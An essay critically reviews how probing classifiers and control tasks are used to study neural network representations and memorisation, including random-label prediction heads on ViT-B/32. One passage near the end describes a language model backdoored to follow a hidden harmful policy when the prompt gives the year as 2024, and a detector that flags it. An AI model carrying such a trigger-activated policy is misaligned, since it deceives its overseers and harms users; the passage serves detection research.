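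We also can't compare selectivities between different tasks. In a second experiment, Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. For the control task, they randomly assigned each vocabulary word one of three rules, which pointed it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control task, a selectivity of −0.7. This doesn't mean that ELMo's vectors contain no grammar, because remembering one of three rules for each word is much easier than remembering one of 45 tags.

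Dropout, the usual way to restrain probes, didn't help with the tags. For the probe with two hidden layers, it raised control accuracy from 93.2% to 94.1%. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout prevented memorisation better than the other regularisers they tried, but they measured training accuracy on labels that were random for every example. In the control task, the probe has to recognise a memorised word in a new sentence, and dropout may well help it do that. Smaller training sets did raise selectivity, which suggests that the real tags take fewer examples to learn than the random ones.

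### Is control accuracy a property of the probe?

Hewitt and Liang write that only the probe can learn a control task. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this by repeating the control task on GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, and on a copy with all its weights reset to random values. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, it would be the same for both models.

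One study compared a linear probe, a probe with hidden layers, and a third method with no separate classifier. The third method puts 200 trainable vectors in front of the text, and GPT-2, with its weights frozen, predicts the tag as if it were the next word.

| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Control task, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, random GPT-2 | Control task, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
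| Linear probe | 89.56% | 48.75% | 38.84% | 35.76% |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.01% | 69.58% | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Trainable prompt | 94.28% | 74.48% | 13.14% | 7.66% |

Control accuracy fell for every method when GPT-2 had random weights, so this accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. The two baselines also lead to different conclusions about the trainable prompt. Its selectivity on the trained network, 19.8 points, is the lowest of the three methods, which suggests that it memorises the most. But on the random network it is barely more accurate than always choosing the most common tag, so it seems to learn almost nothing by itself.

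This is likely because a probe can apply a memorised label only if the representation makes the word easy to recognise. Hewitt and Liang found that the same linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 on ELMo's first layer and 31.4 on its second, and they suggest that words are harder to identify from the second. They also tested an untrained network on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. The linear probe's control accuracy there was about 76%, higher than on either trained layer, whereas Li and colleagues saw control accuracy fall without training. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Li and colleagues also randomised GPT-2's word vectors.

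Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the representation. It is still a fair way to compare two probes on the same representation. But if selectivity is higher at one layer than at another, we can't tell whether that layer encodes more grammar or just makes words harder to identify.

### Should we restrain the probe at all?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train. They define the aim of probing as estimating the *mutual information* between a property *T*, such as a word's tag, and the representation *R*:

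*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

*H*(*T*) is the average number of bits needed to state the tag, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the average number still needed once the representation is known. A probe's cross-entropy on new data, in bits, can't be lower than *H*(*T* | *R*) on average. Subtracting the cross-entropy from *H*(*T*) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. For English tags, *H*(*T*) was 3.61 bits, and a probe on the language model BERT had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. BERT's vectors therefore contain at least 3.38 bits about the tag, or 94% of *H*(*T*).

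On this definition, it makes no sense to ask whether the representation encodes grammar or the probe has learned the task, because a probe can only learn to predict tags from a representation that contains the information. Pimentel and colleagues also object to penalising memorisation, because it is part of knowing a language. They note that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns each word's label from the training set, or the most common label if the word is new. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at looking words up.

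But under the same definition, BERT's vectors can't contain more information about the tags than the sentence does, because BERT computes them from the sentence alone. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, which is almost certain when vectors are made of real numbers, we could in principle recover the sentence from its vectors, so they contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does. The same is true of an untrained network, and of an image network that never gives two different images the same representation. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that with a perfect probe, we would learn about the language and nothing about BERT.

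Their experiments show why real probes behave differently. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context, and calculated

gain = *H*(*T* | fastText vector) − *H*(*T* | BERT vector)

In theory the gain can't be negative, because BERT's vector identifies the word and the word determines the fastText vector. Yet the estimated gain was negative in six of eleven languages. In Turkish, the cross-entropy was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. The information was in BERT's vectors, but it was harder to extract with a probe trained on limited data.

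How easily a probe can extract a property is therefore a more useful question than whether the representation contains it. Pimentel and colleagues also reach this conclusion, and recommend that future work define ease of extraction properly. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two kinds of control, randomising the labels and randomising the representations, are equivalent ways to choose a probe. The equivalence holds only for random controls, so it doesn't cover fastText vectors, which aren't random.

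### Measuring the effort with description length

Voita and Titov propose a measure of ease of extraction based on MacKay's scenario of a sender and a receiver. Here both sides have the representations, and the sender transmits the labels in blocks:

1. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without any help from a probe, at log₂ *K* bits each for *K* classes.
2. Both sides train the same probe on the labels transmitted so far, with the same random seed, so they end up with identical probes.
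3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits, which is 0.15 bits if *p* is 0.9 and 5.5 bits if *p* is 1/45.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with blocks that roughly double in size until the receiver has every label.

The total is the *description length* of the labels given the representations. It is longer when the probe needs more examples to become accurate. Accuracy measures only how well the probe does at the end of training.

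With a probe of two hidden layers on ELMo, the results for about 950,000 words were:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control task | Description length, real tags | Description length, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

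At layer 1, the accuracies differ by less than six points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits to encode. Voita and Titov also used a second code, which counts the bits needed to transmit the probe's weights and removes unneeded units. Of the 1,000 units in each hidden layer, it kept 55 and 35 for the real tags and 272 and 260 for the random ones. A much smaller probe is therefore enough for the real task, and the code sets its size without manual tuning.

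The two measures disagree most strikingly at layer 0, where accuracy is higher on the control task but the description is much shorter for the real tags. Voita and Titov conclude that accuracy gives the wrong result there. That is slightly too harsh, because a word fully determines its random tag but not always its real one, so random tags really are more predictable from vectors without context. Description length measures something different, the effort needed to predict the tags.

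Description length is also more stable than accuracy. Accuracy ranked layer 1 above layer 2 with one random seed and below it with another, whereas description length ranked them the same way for all five seeds. But description length still depends on the type of probe and how it is trained. It also doesn't stop a probe from acting as a dictionary, because the probe can learn the usual tags of common words from a small part of the data. A suitable baseline for this is the 173 kilobits at layer 0. Layer 1 saves 77 kilobits relative to it, and that saving must come from context.

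### How recent studies design their controls

A good control depends on what the training and test examples share. The original design still works for words. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) drew a random tag for each word in six African languages and measured selectivity in seven language models. Selectivity was positive in every layer for every language except Igbo, which the models' training data covered poorly. They couldn't use the same method to probe for the topic of a news article, because each article is a new example with no word-level label to reuse, so they compared those probes with probes fitted to an untrained network.

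The shared item can also be less obvious than a word. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied language models that write out a chain of intermediate steps before answering. They copied the representation at each token in the chain into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question directly. They labelled the representation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" otherwise. For each of 25 reasoning tasks, they trained a linear probe to predict this label from the representation alone.

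The first risk is that the probe memorises its training examples. To guard against this, the researchers divided the questions into five groups and tested the probe on each group after training it on the other four. A random split could have put similar representations from the same chain in both the training and test sets, letting the probe recognise test examples by their resemblance to training examples. The precaution matters because these probes can memorise many labels. For a task about dates, each probe for LLaMA 3.1 8B had about 7,600 training examples with 4,096 numbers each. By the formula above, a least-squares probe would reach about 86% training accuracy on random labels.

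The second risk is position. Representations from early in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by working out the position and predicting its usual success rate. Separating the questions doesn't prevent this, because every chain has a tenth token. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore trained two kinds of control probe:

- For the *origin control*, they drew one random label for each position and gave it to every representation at that position. This is the direct counterpart of a random tag for each word.
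- For the *within-position control*, they shuffled the real labels among all the representations at the same position. The success rate at each position stays the same, but the label no longer depends on anything else about the representation.

They measured performance by the probability that the probe gives a random recovering example a higher score than a random failed one, known as AUROC. Guessing gives 0.5. The averages over the 25 tasks were:

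| Labels | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity against the origin control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity against the within-position control | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The origin control shows that the probes can recognise positions to some extent. The within-position control shows that this could have raised LLaMA's score on the real task to only about 0.05 above guessing, so position explains little of the 0.836. The controls also show that Qwen's probe failed on a task about judging causes, where it scored 0.524 and had a selectivity of −0.021 against the origin control.

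These controls leave open at least one other explanation, which is that the probe has learned to recognise easy questions. If some questions are easy, many representations from their chains will recover the answer. Shuffling labels between questions removes this pattern from the control, so any accuracy the probe gains from it would count towards selectivity. A further control could shuffle the labels within each question, which would keep each question's success rate but remove any other link between representations and labels.

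A control can also be too imprecise to rely on. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) tested whether a language model had trained on a benchmark's questions by probing for a difference between those questions and similar ones it hadn't trained on. A probe can exploit any difference between the two sets, including topic and style, so Braun subtracted an estimate of how much these surface differences contribute at each layer. Braun then shuffled the labels and refitted the probe many times to see what chance would produce. Only one result looked significant, with a *p*-value of 0.0075. But the estimated correction varied more between random splits of the data than the shuffled results did, and including this uncertainty raised *p* to 0.0745. Selectivity is also a difference between two estimates, so its error margin needs to include the uncertainty in both.

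### Decodable, computed or used?

Researchers may draw three different conclusions from a successful probe, and each requires its own evidence. The weakest is that the property is *decodable*, meaning that a probe can predict it from the representation. High accuracy on held-out examples is enough to show this if controls rule out shortcuts such as repeated words and positions. Low accuracy doesn't mean the property can't be decoded, because a different probe, or the same one with more training data, might succeed.

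A stronger conclusion is that the network *computed* the property, or at least made it easier to extract than it was in the input. This requires the probe to do better on the trained network than on the input or an untrained copy. Whether it does can depend on the measure. A linear probe predicted 96.6% of the tags from ELMo's second layer and 96.3% from an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, so training made almost no difference to accuracy. In Voita and Titov's similar comparison on another dataset, encoding the tags took 216 kilobits with ELMo's trained second layer, 294 with a randomised one and 462 with the word vectors alone. By this measure, training clearly made the tags easier to extract, although random layers already achieved over 60% of the saving over word vectors alone. Nor does an improvement over an untrained network prove that the network learned the property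 from labels, since probes found the true CIFAR-10 classes in a network trained on random labels with augmentation.

The strongest conclusion is that the network *uses* the property to produce its output. A probe's accuracy, however high, cannot establish this, because later layers may ignore information that the probe can read. Researchers have to change the representation and observe what happens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying how networks work internally, describes two ways to do this.

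*Amnesic probing* removes the direction that the probe uses. If *w* is the weight vector of a linear probe, the edited representation is

*r*′ = *r* − ((*r*·*w*) ÷ |*w*|²) *w*

This makes *r*′ perpendicular to *w*, so the probe gives every example the same score. If the network then does worse at its own task, it may have relied on the property. But the network may also encode the same information in other directions, so it may still use the property even if its behaviour doesn't change. Researchers therefore often fit a new probe to the edited representations and repeat the removal several times. Each removal can also damage unrelated information, which would make the property look more important than it is.

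In *activation patching*, researchers copy the part of a representation that the probe reads from the network's run on one input into its run on another. If the probe detects positive sentiment, for example, they can copy that part from the run on a positive review into the run on a negative one. If the output then shifts towards the positive answer, this is evidence that the network uses the copied part.

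Mehrafarin and Konstas also intervened on the representations, but their result doesn't show that the models use what the probe detects. For each question, they combined the average recovering representation with the average failed one to get a direction, then turned the direct prompt's representation towards it. LLaMA's accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, but they needed the correct answers to label the representations, and each direction was specific to one question. The probe had used one direction for all the questions in a task, and when they averaged their own directions over a whole task, accuracy stayed at 46%. The probe's weights also pointed in quite a different direction from the difference between the class averages (the median cosine was 0.30, where 1 would mean the same direction). A linear classifier can weight some numbers in a representation only to cancel noise in others, so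 its weights aren't necessarily a good guide to where to intervene.

For some purposes, it only matters whether information can be decoded from a model's representations. Barez and colleagues give the example of a language model that researchers had trained to behave normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to follow a hidden harmful policy when it gave 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built a detector from the average difference between the model's representations of contrasting prompts, such as a yes and a no to the question of whether it was doing something dangerous. The detector distinguished triggered from normal behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. It could not have memorised the trigger or the harmful behaviour, because the prompts used to build it contained neither. A monitor can use the detector to flag the harmful behaviour whether or not the model uses the direction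 that the detector reads, but anyone who wanted to remove the harmful policy by deleting that direction would first have to show that the model uses it.

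## Can a probe read random labels from a network trained on real ones?

A linear probe can learn about 70% of a set of random ImageNet labels from the last layer of a network that trained only on the true ones. The probe stores these labels, since the network's weights contain no information about them. The network's representation helps by making individual images easy to tell apart. This result doesn't yet show that the network memorised its training images, because the experiments so far haven't tested whether new images are harder to tell apart.

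### The experiment

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, by Becker, Konrad and colleagues, trains the probe alongside the network. The network is ViT-B/32, a vision transformer that cuts each image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels and processes them in 12 layers, with 768 numbers per patch. It trains on ImageNet's true labels for 90 epochs, with mirroring as its augmentation. A second linear layer, which the paper calls a random label prediction head, sits next to the normal classifier:

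1. Before training, the researchers give every training image one of 100,000 random labels, which then stays fixed. About 13 images share each label.
2. At each step, the network and its normal classifier learn from the true labels.
3. The head receives the same last-layer representation and learns to predict the random label. Its gradients stop at the head, so the network trains just as it would without one.

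By the end of training, the network classified about 93% of its training images and 67% of the test images correctly. The head predicted about 70% of the random labels, compared with 0.001% from guessing. The head's accuracy began to rise shortly before epoch 20, when the network's training and test accuracy started to diverge.

A head that trains alongside the network might do badly in early epochs only because it has had too little time to learn. Becker and colleagues therefore saved the network after every epoch, froze each copy, and trained a new head on it from scratch, using the same starting weights and random labels each time. The head failed on the untrained network and did poorly on copies from the early epochs, much as in the original run. In another experiment, they attached a separate head after each of the 12 layers. Accuracy was close to zero after the first layer and high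 after the later ones.

They conclude that the head's accuracy measures how much the network has memorised, not how much the head has. The frozen runs show that the network affects that accuracy, because the same head with the same labels went from failure to about 70%. But these runs don't show that the network has memorised anything.

### Which weights hold the labels?

The head has 76.8 million weights (768 × 100,000), or about 60 per training image. The whole of Inception V3 has about 19 per image.

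We can estimate how much the head stored with the calculation used for Inception V3. One of 100,000 labels carries 16.6 bits. With an error rate of 30%, the uncertainty about which predictions are wrong takes up 0.9 bits, and correcting them takes 5.0, which leaves

16.6 − 0.9 − 5.0 = 10.7 bits per image

or about 13.8 million bits in total. Inception V3 stored 11.8 million bits when it trained on random labels with all its weights.

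All of this information must be in the head. The random labels are independent of the images, and no gradient from them reached the network, so the network's weights would be just as likely under any other set of random labels. The head needs 0.18 bits per weight to hold the labels, far below the limit of 2 bits per weight for a linear probe with two classes.

The paper's appendices confirm that accuracy depends on the head. A linear head has one set of 768 weights per label, so adding labels makes it larger. Adding labels also makes each one harder to guess, but the amount of information to store grows much more slowly than the head does:

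| Number of random labels | Weights in the head | Weights per image | Bits per weight for a perfect fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 768,000 | 0.6 | 16.6 |
| 10,000 | 7.68 million | 6 | 2.2 |
| 100,000 | 76.8 million | 60 | 0.28 |
| 1,281,167 (one per image) | 984 million | 768 | 0.025 |

A head with 1,000 labels is therefore too small to fit most of ImageNet, while one with 100,000 has more than enough capacity. In the experiments, accuracy first fell as the number of labels grew, because lucky guesses became rarer, and then rose towards a complete fit. On ImageNet the initial fall was barely visible, since the smallest number of labels tested was 256. Accuracy was higher with a different label for every image than with 100,000 labels, which Becker and colleagues attribute to the head's greater capacity. They also suggest that the 70% may have fallen short of 100% because ViT-B/32 can't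 memorise all of ImageNet. But a larger head reached higher accuracy on the same type of network, so the smaller head must have been at least partly responsible for the shortfall.

Two other experiments varied the head's size more directly. One kept the number of labels at ten and gave the head a hidden layer. Widening that layer greatly raised accuracy on both ImageNet and CIFAR-100. In the other, a small head with 1,024 labels could fit only small subsets of CIFAR-100, although a larger head had fitted the full training set. The paper accepts that the head's size was the limit here, and recommends larger heads for larger datasets. It claims that the head stops mattering once it is big enough.

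An earlier version of the method raises the same problem. Becker and Risse (2024), in *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric*, trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-100 and gave each true class its own head, which had to predict one of ten random labels. The heads came close to 100% accuracy. But each head had only 500 images to fit, and the network's last layer outputs 256 numbers per image. By the formula for binary probes, a linear probe of that size can fit about 73% of all two-class labellings of 500 points in general position, regardless of which network produced the points, so the heads' near-perfect accuracy is weak evidence about the network.

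### What does the network contribute?

Suppose every image has its own label and all representations have the same length. We can then build a head that reads the labels without any training, by copying each image's representation into the weights for its label. The head gives that label the highest score because a vector's dot product with itself is larger than its dot product with any other vector of the same length. The network only has to give every image a different representation, so even an untrained network can work.

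When 13 images share a label, we can set its weights to the sum of their 13 representations. Suppose these have length 1 and point in random directions in a space of *D* dimensions. The scores for an image are then

score of its own label ≈ 1 + noise

score of any other label ≈ noise

The noise has a standard deviation of about √(13 ÷ *D*). If *D* is 768, this is 0.13, and the highest of the 99,999 wrong scores is around 0.6. The right label nearly always scores highest, so accuracy is above 99%. If the same images spread over only 300 dimensions, accuracy drops to about 50%, and with 100 dimensions it drops to a few percent. These numbers are only a guide, because gradient descent can find better weights than these sums. But they show that accuracy can go from almost nothing to almost perfect with no change in the number of images, the labels or the size of the head.

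This calculation doesn't depend on whether the network has trained on the images. The results may instead mean that training teaches the later layers to spread photographs apart, and a large linear head then memorises the labels. Neuroscientists use a similar test to estimate the dimensionality of neurons' responses, not what the neurons have memorised. In *From sensory to perceptual manifolds*, for example, researchers took recordings of responses to eight stimuli and counted how many of the 256 ways to divide the stimuli into two groups a linear classifier could reproduce.

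The results by layer fit this reading well. Later layers receive the image only through the first layer, so the information they use must already be present there. The head fails on the first layer because a linear head can't easily use that information. Becker and colleagues make the same observation, but they attribute the high accuracy in later layers to memorisation.

The earlier study found the opposite pattern with a different kind of head. Becker and Risse attached heads at different depths of VGG-16, and each head included its own copy of all the layers after that point. Accuracy on two random labels rose steeply when the heads started five to seven layers before the output instead of closer to it. A head with its own layers could evidently use image-specific information that would have been hard to extract with a linear head. To check whether extra capacity explained the rise, Becker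 and Risse widened the copied layers in heads that started three layers before the output, and found no significant gain. They didn't repeat this check at the depth where accuracy rose.

The near-zero result after the first layer may also have a more mundane cause. Vision transformers usually classify an image from a *class token*, an extra vector that starts out the same for every image and collects information from the patches layer by layer. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) found that this token hardly changes in the first few layers and changes rapidly in later ones. If the heads used only the class token, the first head had little information about the image, even though the patches contained plenty.

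### Does training spread images apart?

Direct evidence on this comes from other networks, so it is only suggestive. In *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-II*, Kapil and Upla (2026) trained a smaller vision transformer on 100 ImageNet classes and estimated the *intrinsic dimension* of its class-token representations. This is the number of directions in which neighbouring representations vary. It rose quickly early in training, then levelled off in nearly all layers. They measured it on 1,000 validation images, so the increase wasn't limited to training images.

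However, the intrinsic dimension was highest in the eighth layer and fell to one of its lowest values in the twelfth, so random labels should be harder to fit there. The head on ViT-B/32 still reached about 70% in that layer. Intrinsic dimension describes only the close neighbourhood of each representation, so the whole set could still occupy many directions. *From Per-Image Low-Rank to Encoding Mismatch* (2025) reports that in several trained vision transformers, a single set of directions must often be nearly as large as the representation's width to cover almost all images in the last layer.

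An untrained network's outputs can start out much more narrowly arranged. *Learning a Flow to Self-Supervised Representations* (2026) measured how evenly a network with random weights spread its outputs over the available directions. The outputs used about 38% of the possible range on ImageNet, compared with 73% to 81% on four smaller datasets, and the paper describes the ImageNet outputs as cone-like. The network wasn't ViT-B/32, and its training method uses no labels, but a similar cone would explain why a head fails on the untrained ViT-B/32 despite having 60 weights per image.

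Training on true labels may help to separate images of the same class, even though a classifier doesn't need to distinguish between two photographs of the same breed of dog. Training often pulls the last-layer representations of a class towards a single point, but Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) found in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* that the small remaining differences still reflect the structure of the images. They merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into five, trained a network on the merged labels, and recovered the original ten classes by clustering its representations, which shows that a network can preserve distinctions absent from its labels.

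### How strong are the other controls?

Becker and colleagues also compared the head with the full random-label test on CIFAR-100. They trained wide residual networks of different widths, once on true labels with a head attached and once entirely on random labels. Across widths, the head's accuracy and the accuracy of the network trained on random labels had a correlation of 0.93. The paper concludes that a sufficiently large head reflects the network's capacity more than the head's own capacity.

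This control is confounded because a wide residual network's width factor also sets the size of its last representation, which has 64 numbers at a factor of 1 and 128 at a factor of 2. The head has one weight per number for each of its 10,000 labels, so doubling the network's width doubles the number of weights in the head. Both accuracies would rise with width even if they mostly reflected the head's own capacity to fit labels. A fairer test would widen the inner layers and keep the last representation the same size.

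The results on smaller training sets have a similar problem. Random-label accuracy was higher when ViT-B/32 was trained on part of ImageNet, which the paper takes as a sign of more memorisation. But the head stayed the same size, so it had about 1,200 weights per image on 5% of ImageNet, compared with 60 on the full dataset.

The best support for the paper's interpretation comes from an experiment with wrong labels. The researchers replaced 10% of the network's own ImageNet training labels with wrong ones and measured how many of these it fitted, which it could do only by memorising. Dropout, weight decay and label smoothing (training towards slightly less certain labels) all reduced the head's accuracy, which closely tracked the network's accuracy on the wrong labels. With strong weight decay, both fell close to zero. So the head's accuracy can indicate how much a network memorises when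 a regulariser changes both. This doesn't show that the head measures memorisation directly, because a regulariser could reduce memorisation and also leave the representations less spread out.

A comparison with images the network has never trained on would distinguish the two readings. One could train ViT-B/32 on half of ImageNet, freeze it, and fit two identical heads to random labels, one on each half. If the network's memory of its training images helps the head, accuracy should be clearly higher on the half the network trained on. If the network spreads all photographs apart equally well, accuracy should be about the same on both halves. Neither study reports this comparison.

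### What happens when training penalises memorisation?

Becker and colleagues turned the head into a regulariser by adding a penalty to the network's loss:

penalty = −λ log(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the head gives to an image's random label, and λ sets the strength. The penalty is close to zero when the head can only guess, and grows without limit as *p* approaches 1. The head keeps trying to learn the random labels, while the network changes its representations to prevent this. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign. Taken literally, that would reward the network for helping the head, so it is presumably a misprint.)

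On ImageNet, the penalty lowered training accuracy and raised test accuracy from 67.0% to 68.5%, with the best result at λ = 10⁴. Using ten heads with different random labels raised it to 69.2%. Test accuracy didn't improve when the random labels were reshuffled every epoch, which left the head nothing stable to learn. The reshuffling test matters because Becker and Risse had traced most of the gains from their earlier penalty to side effects. That penalty acted partly like a higher learning rate and partly like label smoothing, and gave no benefit once they had tuned the label smoothing.

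The penalty helped more when some of ImageNet's training labels were wrong. With 10% wrong labels, a strong penalty kept the network from fitting many of the wrong labels, while its accuracy on correctly labelled images stayed high. Other regularisers improved test accuracy by similar amounts, so the penalty is more useful as a research tool than as a training method.

On CIFAR-100, the same penalty lowered test accuracy, even when it was weak. It also lowered the accuracy of a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, so the difference from ImageNet probably comes from the data, not the architecture. Becker and colleagues propose that memorisation helps when a dataset has too few examples of each kind of image, as Feldman's long-tail theory predicts. In line with this, the penalty improved test accuracy on ImageNet only when the network trained on a large part of the dataset. Near-duplicates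 explain some of the loss on CIFAR-100, since accuracy fell less on a version of the dataset without duplicates in its test set.

The most direct test of the theory used ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few training images. With a strong penalty, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 images. We would expect this if memorising matters most for rare images, but the penalty could also cause it in another way. If a class has 20 training images, a head that recognises only the class can guess the random label correctly one time in 20. For an ordinary ImageNet class with about 1,300 images, the chance is far smaller. The penalty therefore discourages the network from recognising rare classes at all, whether or not it memorises their images. The earlier study avoided this problem by using a separate head for each class, but no study has used that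 method to test rare classes.

### Does the penalty remove memorisation or move it?

Penalising only the last layer of ViT-B/32 lowered random-label accuracy in layers 10 to 12 and raised it in layers 2 to 6. The researchers describe this as memorisation moving to earlier layers. Classifiers attached to each layer to predict the true classes also became more accurate in the earlier layers. Penalising all 12 layers stopped the shift, but test accuracy no longer improved. Even then, heads inside the last four layers could predict some of the random labels.

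One run penalised only the eighth layer. Random-label accuracy fell almost to zero there, but neighbouring layers lost little, and accuracy soon recovered in the layers that followed. Those later layers receive only the eighth layer's output, which must therefore still have contained enough information to tell the images apart.

The penalty might also hide information only from the head that trained against the network. To check this, Becker and colleagues froze a penalised network and trained a fresh head on the same random labels. It reached 14.65% accuracy, far below the usual 70% but about 15,000 times the chance rate. So the penalty removed most, but not all, of what a linear head could use.

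The appendix gives the penalty strength in this run as 10⁻⁴, as does the published ICLR version, but this is almost certainly a misprint for 10⁴. The weakest penalty in the main ImageNet experiments was 10⁻², and one a hundred times weaker could hardly have cut accuracy from 70% to 15%. A penalty of 10⁴ also gave the best test accuracy.

The check is also incomplete, because the fresh head was trained on the same random labels that the penalty had targeted. With λ above zero, the network receives information about those labels and could learn to spread apart the 13 images that share one. Repeating the check with a new set of random labels would show whether individual images had become harder to recognise in general.

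Another result suggests that the penalised network retains much of what it memorised. The researchers trained a classifier on the normal network's outputs to judge whether an image had been in the training set, a task known as *membership inference*. The classifier was right 64.27% of the time for the normal network and 62.27% for one trained with λ = 10⁴, compared with 50% for guessing. The penalty removed only two of the 14 points above chance, and a classifier trained on the penalised network's own outputs might have detected more memorisation.

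### Why do the scores disagree with Feldman's?

Random-label accuracy doesn't seem to measure memorisation in the usual sense, because it barely correlates with Feldman's measure, which compares a network's accuracy on an image with and without that image in its training set. Becker and colleagues averaged the head's accuracy on each CIFAR-100 training image over 50 runs and found a correlation of only 0.08 with Feldman's scores, so one measure accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the other. Noise can't explain this, because repeated estimates of the head's accuracy on each image had a correlation of about 0.9 with each other.

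The proposed explanation is that Feldman's score measures generalisation rather than memorisation. If a training set contains two nearly identical photographs of an unusual dog, the network can label one correctly after training on the other, so both get a low score even if the network has memorised them. Random labels can't be inferred from similar images, so the head's accuracy doesn't depend on whether the network generalises.

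This is a reasonable account of the difference, but it weakens the case for calling the head's accuracy memorisation by the network. Averaged over all training images, Feldman's score is roughly the generalisation gap, because it is the accuracy on images included in training minus the accuracy on images left out. With the penalty on CIFAR-100, training accuracy stayed above 99.9% while test accuracy fell, so the gap grew. By Feldman's measure, the network therefore memorised more, even though the head's accuracy fell to chance in the same runs.

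The low correlation is also hard to reconcile with the explanation based on spread. Unusual images tend to have high Feldman scores, and they should also be further from their neighbours, which ought to make them easier for a head to single out. Something else must determine which images the head learns most easily, and we don't yet know what.

### Fitting a probe on a model's own training images

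Anyone who fits a probe with many classes should first work out how many weights it has per example:

weights per example = (numbers in the representation × number of classes) ÷ number of examples

A linear probe that sorts ImageNet into its 1,000 classes from a representation of 768 numbers has 0.6 weights per training image, so it can't memorise much. A probe that names 10,000 people in 100,000 photographs from a representation of the same size has 77 weights per image, which is more than the head that learned 70% of ImageNet's random labels had. Its training accuracy would mean very little without a control run on random labels.

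Testing the probe on images held back from it solves this problem only if the network didn't train on them either. ViT-B/32 classified 93% of its training images correctly but only 67% of new ones. A probe for the true classes could score close to 93% on the network's training images, even ones the probe hadn't seen, because the network has already arranged them by label. To show that a network has memorised its training images, a researcher would also need to fit a probe to random labels on an equal number of new images and find that it does worse on those.
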